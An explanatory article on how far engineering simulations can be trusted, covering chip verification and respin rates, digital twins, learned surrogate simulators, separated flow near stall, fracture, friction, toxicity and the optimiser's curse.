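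A modern transistor's device model can have hundreds of constants, which the manufacturer fits to measurements. But transistors vary from one chip to the next, so engineers repeat the simulation at several process corners, which are extreme combinations such as all transistors slow or all transistors fast, and usually at several temperatures and supply voltages. Suppose a signal has to cross part of a chip within 1 nanosecond. It takes 0.80 nanoseconds with typical transistors and 0.96 at a corner where everything takes 20% longer, so the design passes.

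A circuit that passes early simulations may still fail after layout, when the designers have decided where every component and wire goes. Early simulations treat wires as perfect conductors, but real wires have resistance and store charge with whatever lies next to them. Engineers call these parasitic effects and can calculate them only once the wires have a shape. A wire with 1,000 ohms of resistance and 100 femtofarads of capacitance takes about 0.07 nanoseconds to swing halfway to its new voltage. Adding that to the slow-corner delay gives 1.03 nanoseconds, so the signal arrives too late. Parasitic effects matter even more at radio frequencies, including in the radio chips that AI systems have begun to design.

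### Circuits as ones and zeros

SPICE is far too slow for a processor with billions of transistors. Logic simulation ignores voltages and treats every signal as a one or a zero. It usually runs on the register-transfer-level (RTL) description, which is code that specifies what each storage cell will hold after the next clock tick. A test program supplies inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones.

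Digital logic can be simulated exactly, without a mesh or a turbulence model, but there are too many cases to test them all. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs per second would take about 10²² years. Engineers instead test a small selection and measure its coverage, such as the share of lines of code that ran or the share of listed situations that came up. Even full coverage can miss faults, because a faulty line can run many times without receiving the input that exposes the fault. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Ashish Darbari, who heads the verification firm Axiomise, complains that teams run 10,000 or 100,000 simulated inputs while nobody asks about the boundary conditions. He says his firm finds such errors within two or three weeks on project after project, though he has a commercial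 interest in saying so. Formal tools can prove that a circuit has a given property for every possible input, but only if someone has thought to specify that property.

Even with faster hardware, simulation covers only a short period of a chip's operation. Siemens (2026) announced that a prototyping system used with NVIDIA had run trillions of clock cycles of a chip design within days, before the chip was manufactured. That is a lot for a simulation, but a physical chip running at one gigahertz completes a trillion cycles in less than 17 minutes.

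Logic simulation also leaves out some physics. When a signal passes between two parts of a chip that run on separate clocks, it may change just as a storage cell reads it, and the cell can stay between one and zero for a while. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* reports that simulating an RTL model cannot reveal the resulting bugs, and that 88% of the custom chip designs in its survey had two or more separate clocks. To find these bugs, engineers need a later, more detailed model that includes timing, or a separate tool that inspects the places where signals cross between clocks.

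### How often the first chip works

Chip makers have strong reasons to find mistakes before manufacture. The masks used to print a chip's layers cost tens of millions of dollars at the 3-nanometre generation, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Verification Academy, a training site run by Siemens, reports that custom-chip projects spend an average of 49% of their time on verification, which means checking that the design does what its specification requires.

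Even so, most chips need at least one corrected version, or respin, before production. The best-known figures come from a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, conducts every two years with the Wilson Research Group. Between 2010 and 2020, 30% to 33% of respondents reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version needed no respin, except in 2018, when 26% did, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. The share was 24% in 2022 and 14% in 2024. In the latest edition it is 5%, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

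It is unclear how far to trust that fall. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 320 respondents working on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, and chance alone would be a poor explanation for a drop from 14%. A change in who answered is a more serious possibility. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that recruitment moved from industry lists to a commercial sample provider in 2024, and warns against direct comparison with earlier years. However, the 2024 edition's report, Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, still describes sampling from lists.

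The 2024 and 2026 editions are easier to compare with each other, although many people skipped certain questions in 2024. The 2026 respondents also included unusually many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. The older figure of about 30% seems safer to rely on, since it held for a decade under one method. Even at that rate, roughly two in three first versions needed a respin.

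Respondents most often blame faults in the logic. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, found in 2020 that these came mainly from design errors, and that changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications were another common source. Trouble with tuning analogue circuits contributed to 41% of the respins. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports growing shares for manufacturing yield, reliability, safety and security in 2024, and the 2026 answers add firmware, power and timing. These are the respondents' own diagnoses, and Foster cautions that the survey doesn't establish what caused the decline in first-time-right designs. He suspects that faults increasingly come from interactions between parts. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail under real operating conditions even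 when every block is correct, coverage is complete and every formal property has been proven.

A false-pass rate of 95% would be too harsh a reading of the survey. One fault among billions of transistors is enough to require a respin, even if the rest of the chip works exactly as simulated. A chip that matches its simulation perfectly can also need a respin because the customer changed the specification. Some large chip makers budget for as many as four respins, according to a Synopsys executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering, and a company that expects to build a second version has less reason to simulate the first one exhaustively.

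A chip that reaches production can still have faults. In the survey, 98% of respondents who work on FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, reported at least one non-trivial bug that reached production.

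## What do digital twins and learned simulators add?

The simulations described so far predict how a type of bracket, wing or chip will behave. A digital twin simulates one particular object and is updated with data from that object. A learned simulator, also called a surrogate, is a machine-learning model that approximates a slower simulator. Engineers sometimes combine the two, because an ordinary solver may be too slow for a twin that has to keep up with a running machine.

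### The update loop

Michael Grieves, who worked on product lifecycle management, presented the idea of the digital twin in 2002, and the name emerged at NASA around 2010. Definitions have multiplied since. Under the fairly strict one in the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a digital twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, is updated dynamically with data from the physical system, can make predictions, and informs decisions "that realize value". Information must also flow in both directions between the twin and the physical system.

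A digital twin works in a loop. Sensors measure the object, and a program adjusts the model to fit the readings. The model then predicts what would happen under each available option, and a person or an automatic controller chooses one. The sensors record how the object responds, and those readings start the next round. The twin of a wind farm might repeat this loop in real time, and that of an aircraft engine only after each flight.

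Suppose the aluminium bracket is already on the wall with a gauge at its tip. Its stiffness here means the load needed for each millimetre of sag. The beam formula gives about 44 newtons per millimetre (N/mm), but bolts and alloys vary, so the engineer assumes a standard deviation of 4. Under 100 newtons the tip sags 2.5 mm, which implies a stiffness of 40 N/mm, and the gauge's own error gives that figure a standard deviation of 2. If both errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule weights each estimate by one over its squared standard deviation:

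new estimate = (44/4² + 40/2²) / (1/4² + 1/2²) = 40.8 N/mm

new standard deviation = 1/√(1/4² + 1/2²) ≈ 1.8 N/mm

The operator can now use the model to decide how much load to allow. Suppose the tip may sag by at most 3 mm, and the operator plans for a stiffness two standard deviations below the estimate. The highest permitted load was 3 × (44 − 8) = 108 newtons before the measurement and is 3 × (40.8 − 3.6), or about 112 newtons, after it. The operator can load the bracket slightly more even though it turned out softer than expected, because the two-standard-deviation margin shrank by more than the estimate fell.

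At 112 newtons the model predicts a sag of about 2.7 mm, which can be checked against the gauge. A reading of 3.5 mm would be too far off to be gauge error, and might mean that a bolt has loosened. Averaging that reading into the old estimate would be a mistake, because the formula assumes constant stiffness. The National Academies conclude that a twin needs continual verification and validation, because the object, its sensors and the questions people ask about it all change.

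In the earlier example, calibration went wrong when an engineer tuned the program to a 100 mm bracket and then used it for a 50 mm one. A digital twin largely avoids this problem if it is used only to predict the bracket that supplied its data. The problem returns when someone uses the same twin to design the next bracket.

### Designs that nobody has built

A "digital twin" of an unbuilt design is an ordinary simulation, because there is no physical object to update it from. It can produce false passes for the same reasons as any other simulation.

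A "digital twin" doesn't always have a physical counterpart. Grieves (2019), in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems*, uses "Digital Twin Prototype" for the design version and "Digital Twin Instance" for the twin of an individual manufactured object. Sandia National Laboratories' *Digital engineering* also allows a twin to represent an "intended" product. Poechgraber (2023), in *Digital Twin Preparation for the Prototyping Phase*, uses a stricter scheme in which a digital model exchanges no data automatically with the object, a digital shadow receives data from it, and a digital twin exchanges data both ways. Under that scheme, a twin is possible only from the prototyping phase onwards. Even Grieves writes that without its physical counterpart the digital twin is "merely a digital fantasy". So if a company reports that an AI-designed part passed its tests on a digital twin, it's worth asking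 which physical object, if any, supplied the data.

Measurements on a first prototype can improve the simulation of a second, and one agent in the RoboBuilder study tuned its own simulator. For the same reason, a digital twin can replace some physical tests when a manufacturer changes one component of a product already in service. Most of the product stays the same, and years of measurements may still apply to the unchanged parts.

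Evertiq's *Digital twins in the automotive industry*, a trade-press interview, describes such a case at the vehicle-parts maker ZF's plant in Wrocław, Poland. Krzysztof Hyzopski, who leads a simulation group there, says his team built a model of a product from hundreds of combinations of its critical parameters, including values outside the permitted tolerances. When a supplier delivers a part that is slightly out of specification, the engineers use the model to decide whether the deviation matters. Previously, they might have sent the part back. When a supplier or component changes, they try the change in the model before stopping the line to introduce it.

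Hyzopski says that the model has shortened physical testing and sometimes eliminated a test. Vibration tests take days or weeks, durability tests take months, and a test bench may have no free slot for half a year. But he says that such a model must account for everything the real test checks, and that building it takes a tremendous amount of work. He doesn't say how many tests the model replaced or how often it was wrong. It may not be a digital twin in the National Academies' sense, because he describes a model of a product type rather than one that follows an individual unit.

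The National Academies report that publicity about digital twins outweighs the evidence of their success, a view they heard at several information-gathering sessions. The US Air Force has a programme to build twins of individual airframes to plan maintenance, but the National Academies found significant gaps to close before the military could adopt it. They also describe using such simulations to choose which physical tests to run and where to put the sensors, which is a more modest use than replacing the tests.

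### Learning from a solver

Digital twins don't help much with a new design, but learned simulators can, because they let developers try far more candidates. A single detailed simulation of the air around a car can take hours (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*). Developers build a learned simulator much as they build a learned interatomic potential, but they train the neural network on a flow solver's results for many car shapes, and it has to predict the result from the shape alone.

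*CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven such models on a public collection of more than 8,000 simulated cars. Transolver, one of the better ones, took about 30 milliseconds to predict the pressure at 10,000 points on a car's surface. Models of this family took one to two seconds to cover every point of the solver's own mesh, about 455,000 on average, which is still thousands of times faster than a simulation lasting several hours. But the training data require solver runs first. Unless somebody else has already produced the data, a model trained on 5,000 runs saves computing only after designers have used it more than about 5,000 times, though an AI system searching through shapes can reach that number quickly.

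The faster predictions lose some accuracy and, as with learned potentials tested only against DFT, comparing them with the solver measures only part of their error. When Elrefaie and colleagues divided the size of the error in predicted pressures by the size of the pressures, Transolver averaged 0.15 on cars of familiar types. The simulations in their collection solve for averaged flow with a turbulence model, so a network that imitated them perfectly would also reproduce the turbulence model's errors. Suppose a solver understates a car's drag by 5% and the network comes within 1% of the solver. The network's answer is then roughly 4% to 6% too low, but this kind of benchmark would show an error of at most 1%. More training on the same solver can't correct the solver's own 5% error.

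### Searching with a learned simulator

A neural network is also differentiable, which means a program can calculate how the predicted result would change if each part of the shape moved slightly. An optimiser can then adjust the whole shape in the direction that improves the predicted result, without trying changes one at a time.

In *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration at DeepMind of design with a learned simulator. One task was to reshape a wing's cross-section, using ten movable control points, to minimise drag for a given lift. They trained the simulator on results from OpenFOAM, a widely used flow solver, for randomly varied wing shapes. For comparison, they ran DAFoam, a specialised program for this kind of optimisation.

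| Method | Drag coefficient | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One learned simulator | 0.01919 | 21 seconds |
| Five learned simulators together | 0.01898 | 62 seconds |
| DAFoam | 0.01902 | 1,021 seconds |

The single network produced a wing with a slightly too rounded front and about 0.9% more drag than DAFoam's. When the optimiser used the average of five networks, each trained on a different part of the data, it matched DAFoam almost exactly. Part of the speedup may come from hardware, since the networks ran on a powerful graphics processor and DAFoam ran on an eight-core workstation.

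The drag figures again come from OpenFOAM, which Allen and colleagues call the "ground-truth" simulator. DAFoam is also built to work with OpenFOAM. The study therefore shows that a learned simulator can quickly find a design that performs well in the simulator that produced its training data. It includes no measurements of a physical wing, so it gives no false-pass rate.

A learned simulator doesn't necessarily reproduce every fault of the solver it was trained on. In another task, Allen and colleagues designed jointed tools to catch or steer water. In their conventional solver, water particles could get stuck between the joints. The learned simulator had trained on simpler scenes where this never happened, and its water behaved more plausibly.

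### Unfamiliar shapes

The water tasks also give some evidence that learned simulators can handle new designs. The training scenes contained one to four straight obstacles, yet the optimiser found curved, many-jointed tools that worked when Allen and colleagues ran them in the conventional solver. They suspect the network learned local rules for how water collides with a surface, which apply whatever the overall shape. Airflow around a car is probably harder to predict, because a change in the roofline can alter the flow behind the whole car. *Dflow-SUR* (2025) describes surrogates in aerodynamic design as interpolating within their existing data, with much greater uncertainty outside it.

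Elrefaie and colleagues tested this by leaving one type of car at a time out of the training data. Transolver's error on the omitted type was 0.17 for notchbacks (cars with a distinct boot), 0.24 for estate cars and 0.49 for fastbacks (cars whose roofs slope down to the tail). But fastbacks make up most of the collection, so leaving them out also cut the training set to less than half its size in the other two tests. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of unfamiliar shapes from the effect of having less data.

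In a harder test, Nerrise and colleagues applied models trained on one family of notchbacks to four independent sets of simulations. Transolver's pressure error on the original family was 0.042. The table shows its error on each new set before and after further training on ten simulations from that set, and its error on the original family after that training.

| New set | Before | After | Original notchbacks, after |
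|---|---|---|---|
| Road cars with varied rear ends | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Quarter-scale SUVs | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Ahmed bodies (simplified car shapes) | 1.04 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Windsor bodies (simplified, square-backed) | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

On this measure, a program that predicted zero pressure everywhere would have an error of exactly 1. Without retraining, a model that was excellent on its own set of cars did about that badly on two of the other sets, and not much better on the rest. The cause could be shape, but the sets also differ in solver, turbulence model, scale and air speed. A designer with a new kind of vehicle could still face several of these differences at once.

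Training the model on ten new simulations helped a great deal, but it made the model several times worse on the cars it was originally trained on. Mixing some of the old simulations into the new training mostly prevented this and kept the error on the original cars below 0.1. In 23 of 40 comparisons across the different models and sets, a model trained from scratch on the same ten simulations predicted surface pressure or friction more accurately than one that started from an existing model.

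A model that predicts pressure better doesn't always predict drag better. For the SUVs, further training of a model called DoMINO gave lower errors in pressure and surface friction than training it from scratch, but nearly three times the error in drag. Drag is a sum over the whole surface, so small errors in the same direction can matter more than larger ones that cancel out. A designer who wants low drag needs to know the error in drag, and *CarBench*, for one, doesn't measure it.

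A learned simulator will produce a pressure map even for a shape unlike those it was trained on, and the map may look reasonable even if it is wrong. Refining the mesh, the usual check on a solver, doesn't expose errors in what the network has learned. Designers can instead rerun the best few designs on the solver the network learned from, as Allen and colleagues did. This takes a few slow simulations instead of thousands, and it can expose errors the network added but not those it copied from the solver.

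## Which physical phenomena still resist faithful simulation?

A learned simulator copies the errors of its solver, so it matters where solvers go wrong. They are already reliable for some problems. A finite-element program with a fine enough mesh usually predicts the stresses in a metal part to within a few percent if the load is known, the alloy has been measured well, and the stresses are far below the level that would permanently bend the part. Its predictions are less accurate right at joints and sharp corners. Solvers also predict smooth airflow along a wing fairly well.

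Simulations fail for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Faster computers help with turbulent flow because they allow smaller grid cells. They help much less with fracture, friction, manufacturing variation or toxicity, where someone must first measure data that the simulator lacks.

### Separated flow

Most airflow simulations average over the turbulent eddies, and these simulations are least reliable where the air has separated from the surface. Airliners come close to separation on every flight. For take-off and landing, they extend slats at the front of the wing and flaps at the back, which give more lift at low speed. Tilting the wing further upwards adds lift until the air separates over so much of the wing that it stalls. The maximum lift determines how slowly the aircraft can safely fly.

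Since 2010 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has held workshops in which groups simulate the same aircraft and usually compare their results with wind-tunnel measurements. *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews the first four, over which participation grew from 21 groups to 44. The results generally agreed much better at low angles of attack than near maximum lift.

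Programming differences explain part of the disagreement. In 2017, only 6 of 19 codes fully matched the reference results on a simple test of one common turbulence model. Nearly all the codes passed a similar test in 2022, yet codes that had passed still disagreed about the aircraft. When averaged-flow simulations did get the maximum lift about right, it was typically because they had too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the body, and the two errors partly cancelled. In 2022, such simulations also failed to predict the effect of changing the flap angle, even with the wing at a low angle. This is a serious weakness because design work consists largely of comparing one setting with another.

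The fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop, in August 2024, added components to an aircraft one at a time. Its *Committee Summary* (2024) gives preliminary figures for the scatter in the lift coefficient, a standard measure of lift that adjusts for speed and wing size. Scatter here means 2√3 times the standard deviation, which would be the full width of the range if the results were evenly spread. Near maximum lift, the scatter was as follows:

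| Method | Slats only | Slats and flaps | Slats, flaps and engine housings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged flow | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Hybrid (averages near the surface, computes large eddies elsewhere) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Large-eddy simulation with a formula for the air next to the surface | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The committee would expect different wind tunnels to agree to within about 0.01 for a simpler version of the aircraft. It concludes that scatter near maximum lift is "not going away over time". Every averaged-flow entry also showed false patches of separation behind the slat brackets, while methods that compute large eddies gave more realistic patterns.

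More computing power should therefore help, but it may not be enough. On a plain wing and body, the large-eddy results seemed to approach two different lift coefficients, about 1.02 and 1.08, as the grids got finer. These simulations are sensitive to where the thin layer of air on the wing changes from smooth to turbulent, and the committee wants experiments to measure where this happens. For averaged-flow simulations near maximum lift, the committee couldn't tell whether the grids were still too coarse or the method itself was inadequate. Rumsey doubts that machine learning will soon produce a turbulence model good enough for such aircraft, because existing learned models tend to work only on flows very similar to their training data. NASA nevertheless aims to predict maximum lift as accurately as certification flight tests measure it, and to develop large-eddy simulations that come within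 5%.

### The NREL wind-turbine comparison

Participants in the later workshops shared preliminary results for months beforehand. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) organised a stricter comparison in 2000, in which participants had to predict measurements they had not seen (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001, *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel*).

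The turbine had two blades and a rotor 10 metres across. It turned at 72 revolutions per minute and was rated at 19.8 kilowatts, according to *NREL Phase VI wind turbine in the dusty environment* (2023). It was stall-regulated, meaning that in strong winds the air separates from the blades, which limits the power. NREL had tested the turbine outdoors for more than ten years, but the wind there was never steady, so the laboratory moved it into a NASA wind tunnel with a test section 24.4 metres high and 36.6 metres wide, the largest in the world.

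The measurements were unusually good. The wind speed typically stayed within 0.1 metres per second (m/s) of its target, and the system recalibrated all 155 pressure sensors on the blades every half hour. Pressure readings taken a week apart were almost identical. By May 2000 the team had recorded more than 1,700 test conditions.

NREL then invited experts to predict the results for 20 of these conditions without seeing the data. Thirty people from 18 organisations took part, using 19 modelling tools. NREL agreed to keep the individual predictions anonymous, since a bad one could embarrass the person who made it. Most of the tools divided each blade into short strips and calculated the force on each strip from the measured lift and drag of a wing section that doesn't rotate. A few solved for the flow around the whole rotor.

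The easiest condition was a steady 7 m/s wind blowing straight at the rotor, which Simms and colleagues considered too slow to cause stall anywhere on the blades. Predictions still ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value for power, and from 85% to 150% for the force bending the blades. In stronger winds, with the blades in stall, the range for power was 30% to 275%. The range for bending in stall is 60% to 125% in the summary, but 75% to 150% at 25 m/s in a more detailed passage.

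Bad measurements are an unlikely explanation, because the measured values often lay near the middle of the predictions. The participants suspected their own modelling choices. Everyone received the same description of the turbine, including several sets of wind-tunnel data for the blade's cross-section, but each modeller had to choose a set and adjust it for rotation. Simms and colleagues deliberately left these choices open because modellers face them in ordinary work, so the test measured the reliability of the programs together with their users. Some predictions of total power or bending were right only because errors on the inner and outer parts of the blade cancelled, and the same calculations would have misled a designer deciding where to strengthen the blade.

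One program did much better than the rest. It solved the equations for averaged flow in three dimensions and predicted the forces along the blade well, even in deep stall. But it took days to run one case and could handle only wind from straight ahead. Its user said it had also done poorly on some other blade sections.

Faster computers have made this approach more practical. Griffin, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated the same rotor at 7 m/s with about 69 million cells in *Predicting the onset of airfoil stall in transitional and turbulent flows*. Both a standard turbulence model and their improved version predicted the torque to within the experimental uncertainty. The standard model overstated the thrust, the force pushing the rotor downwind, by 4.8%, while the improved model was off by 0.2%. In the improved simulation, some air separated near the rear edge along almost half the blade's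 length. If that is right, the 7 m/s case was not as easy to simulate as it seemed in 2000.

*NREL Phase VI Rotor*, a benchmark of ExaWind, the open-source software that Griffin and colleagues used, describes its results as reasonable. At 15 m/s, however, the predicted torque depended on whether the simulation treated all the air next to the blade as turbulent. Simulating eight revolutions, less than seven seconds of real time, took about 55 hours on 1,440 processor cores.

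This is a big improvement on most of the predictions made in 2000, but this time the test wasn't blind. The measurements have been public for years, and Griffin and colleagues tuned two constants of their model on the same wing section that the blade uses. They call the rotor result preliminary and leave deep stall to future work.

The experts in 2000 also had significantly more information than a modeller would have about a proposed prototype, such as a new turbine designed by an AI system. One participant said that European manufacturers had been moving from stall-regulated turbines to ones that limit their power by turning the blades, partly because the loads under stall regulation were so hard to predict. Choosing a design that is easier to simulate is sometimes more practical than improving the simulator.

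### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points lead to completely different paths. Suppose an error doubles every second. A rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶, about the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic, will be as large as the quantity itself after about 53 seconds. Measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extends a forecast by only 20 seconds. More computing therefore helps very little if the designer needs to know exactly where something will be long after the start.

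Averages may still be predictable, as they are in molecular dynamics. The NREL turbine showed a similar difference between single events and averages. Simms and colleagues plotted the forces on a blade over 36 consecutive rotations, with the wind 30 degrees to one side. The curves nearly coincided while the air stayed attached to the blade, but differed considerably from one rotation to the next once it separated. No simulation could match all of these differing rotations, so NREL compared the predictions with the measured average.

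An average over one simulation is useful only if it doesn't depend on the starting point. Rumsey reports that simulations of a wing near stall sometimes settled into a flow with far too much separation and never recovered. Starting from a finished solution at a lower angle of attack sometimes avoided this. A designer who runs the program only once can't tell whether another starting point would have given a different lift.

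A simulation that predicts average loads accurately may still get extreme loads wrong. A blade may break under the largest load in twenty years, and a simulation that covers ten minutes probably won't include that load. More computing helps here because the designer can run many simulations and count how often large loads occur, but only if the model is still accurate under those loads.

### Fracture and fatigue

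Elastic stress depends mainly on a part's shape, stiffness and load, but fracture also depends on small flaws that drawings don't show. When a ductile metal tears, tiny holes typically open around impurities, grow and join up. In fatigue, a small crack grows slightly with each load cycle.

For many aluminium alloys, crack growth per cycle is roughly proportional to (S√a)³, where S is the range of stress in the cycle and a is the depth of the crack. Suppose the vibrating bracket from the first section breaks when a crack is 2.5 mm deep. A bracket with an initial flaw of 0.1 mm would then last about 2.7 times as long as one with a flaw of 0.4 mm, though both have the same drawing and the same calculated stress. Because the stress is cubed, a bracket whose true stress is 10% above the calculated value would last about 25% fewer cycles than predicted.

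Sandia National Laboratories has organised three blind tests of how well engineers can predict the tearing of metal. Teams receive measurements from simple specimens of the metal to calibrate their models. They then use any method they like to predict how a part with an unfamiliar shape will deform and break, and submit their answers before seeing the test results. More than one laboratory carries out the physical tests, so that a mistake at one doesn't decide the outcome.

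Thirteen teams entered the first round, using methods that ranged from simple engineering calculations to elaborate simulations at several scales. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports that the predictions varied widely, with "a striking lack of consistency across research groups". The third round, issued in 2017, used a 3D-printed stainless-steel bar with holes and internal cavities that no ordinary machine tool could have made. Teams received results from plain and notched specimens printed on the same plate as the bar, along with X-ray scans of the actual bars.

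*The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports that the teams generally predicted overall deformation and failure better than teams in earlier rounds did. The organisers attribute this to more mature models and to lessons from those rounds. That seems plausible, but the metal, the shape and the data changed between rounds, so the improvement is hard to measure. The teams also had scans of the finished bar, so they could include its real cavities in their models. A designer can't do this for a part that hasn't been built.

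### Friction and wear

Friction between two surfaces depends on their roughness, on any oil, dirt or oxide between them, and often on what has already rubbed against them. Simulators usually replace these details with one number, the coefficient of friction μ, and treat the surfaces as slipping when the sideways force exceeds μ times the force pressing them together.

Suppose a walking robot puts 50 newtons of weight on one foot, and the friction coefficient μ is between 0.4 and 0.6 depending on the floor. The foot will slip at a sideways force between 20 and 30 newtons, so a robot that pushes with 25 will walk on some floors and fall on others. In a simulation with μ fixed at 0.55, it walks every time. Contact is harder to simulate than bending because a small error in μ can change whether the robot falls, while a small error in stiffness causes only a small error in the sag.

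Engineers have measured friction in bolts for decades and still allow for a wide range. The usual formula for the clamping force is F = T/(Kd), where T is the tightening torque, d is the diameter of the bolt and K is a factor that depends mostly on friction. For a 6 mm bolt tightened to 10 newton-metres, a K of 0.15, reasonable for oiled threads, gives about 11,100 newtons. If the threads are dry and rough and K is 0.25, the same torque reading on the wrench corresponds to about 6,700 newtons.

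Calibrating the simulator to one bolt won't remove this uncertainty, because the next bolt may have a different K. Where the clamping force matters, engineers can measure how much each bolt stretches, which gives the force without any assumption about friction. They can also run the simulation over the plausible range of K and accept only designs that work throughout it.

Wear is usually even harder to simulate. In a common model, the volume of material lost equals a constant times the load and the sliding distance, divided by the hardness of the surface. The constant can change by a factor of ten or more if the lubrication fails. A program can solve this equation almost instantly, but it needs the constant for these two surfaces after a year of use, and the only dependable way to find that is to rub them together for a long time.

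### Differences between the drawing and the part

Even a perfect simulation of a drawing may not describe the manufactured part, whose dimensions can differ from those drawn. For example, a bracket might be 5 mm thick on paper, with a calculated bending stress of 120 MPa and a limit of 140 MPa. Bending stress is inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, so the stress rises to 130 MPa if the bracket is made 4.8 mm thick, and exceeds the limit if it is thinner than about 4.63 mm. The same error has a larger effect on thinner parts. Losing 0.2 mm from a plate 1 mm thick raises its bending stress by 56%, and an optimiser minimising weight will often make parts thin.

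The number of bad brackets depends on how much the thickness varies. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, about one bracket in 10,000 is too thin. If the standard deviation is 0.2 mm, about 300 in 10,000 are. A computer can run the calculation for thousands of slightly different brackets in seconds, much as chip designers simulate slow and fast transistors. But somebody has to measure real brackets from the factory to find the actual standard deviation.

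3D printing adds variation in the material. In *Sandia Fracture Challenge 3*, Karlson, Alleman and colleagues (2019) describe how one team dealt with uncertainty about both the shape and the metal of the printed bar. The team used a model in which the metal's strength depends on the direction and speed of loading, fitted it to the test specimens, and estimated statistically how much the remaining uncertainties mattered. The specimens came from the same printing plate as the bar. Another machine or batch of powder might produce different metal, which would require new specimens.

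### Toxicity

Scientists know most of the physics of a turbulent flow or a tearing bar, even if they can't solve the equations in full or lack some of the inputs. But nobody can write down all the equations for how a new molecule affects a whole body.

Some parts of the problem do have equations. In the simplest model, the concentration of a drug in the blood after an injection is (D/V)e^(−kt), where D is the dose, V the effective volume it spreads through, k the rate at which the body removes it and t the time. A 500-milligram dose with an effective volume of 50 litres gives an initial concentration of 10 milligrams per litre. If the body removes half of the remaining drug every 2.5 hours, about 0.6 milligrams per litre remain after ten hours. Researchers have to measure V and k or estimate them from similar compounds.

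The formula doesn't predict what those 10 milligrams per litre will do. The effect can be indirect, as it is with paracetamol, which is quite safe for most people at normal doses. The liver turns a small part of each dose into a reactive substance, which another substance in the liver neutralises. A large overdose uses up the protective substance, and liver cells start to die. Researchers can now simulate this because they have studied the pathway for decades, largely as a result of poisonings. With a new molecule, they don't know in advance which breakdown products will form, which of the body's many thousands of proteins those products will touch, or how the immune system will react. Docking can check the molecule only against proteins that researchers already suspect, and with the high error rates described earlier.

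Programs that predict toxicity therefore rely heavily on statistical patterns in compounds that people have already tested. Unlike the learned simulators of the previous section, they have no slower, more exact solver to be checked against. If such a program predicts that a strange new molecule is harmless, the next check is to expose cells to it, then usually animals, and eventually people.

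## Why does an optimiser find a simulator's errors?

A simulator's errors do more harm when people use it to choose among many designs than when they use it to check one. For any design,

simulated score = true quality + error

where the error is whatever the simulator gets wrong about that design, and higher scores are better. A design can come top because it is good or because the simulator flatters it. Anyone who picks the highest score is selecting for both.

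Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest case, three options have the same true value, and an analyst estimates each one with a bell-curve error that averages zero. The highest of the three estimates overstates the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it overstates it by 1.54.

The curse is weaker when one option is much better than the rest, because errors then decide the winner less often. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 standard deviations for three options spaced one standard deviation apart. The original figures for this case, including 0.22 for the same three options, were wrong because of a mistake in the simulation that produced them. Errors that all the options share also weaken the curse, since they don't help any one option to win.

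### Simulation optimisation bias

Roboticists have a version of this result for simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, studied controllers, the programs that decide how a robot moves. Nobody knows a robot's exact friction or mass, so they drew n sets of plausible values at random and scored each controller θ by its average performance Ĵ(θ) in the n resulting simulators. Let J(θ) be its average over all plausible values. The simulation optimisation bias is

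E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where E means the average over repeated draws. The first term is the score that the search can expect to report, and the second is the best performance that any controller can really achieve. The proof takes two lines:

1. For any particular controller θ′, the highest score is at least as high as that controller's own score, so max Ĵ(θ) ≥ Ĵ(θ′).
2. Averaging over the draws gives E[max Ĵ(θ)] ≥ J(θ′), and since this holds for every θ′, it holds for the best one.

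The controller that the search picks can't perform better than the best one, so on average its score overstates its performance by at least this bias. Muratore and colleagues also show that the expected bias never grows as n increases.

They then tried their controllers on two real devices, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Each controller got 40 trials with the ball and 10 with the pole. Controllers trained on a single set of values, supplied by the manufacturer, had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices they failed all but two of the ball trials and every pole trial.

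### A worked example

Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. On average, a design's true quality is 1²/(1² + 0.5²) = 0.8 of its score. The expected results for the top-scoring design are as follows.

| Designs tried | Best score | Its true quality | Overestimate |
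|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

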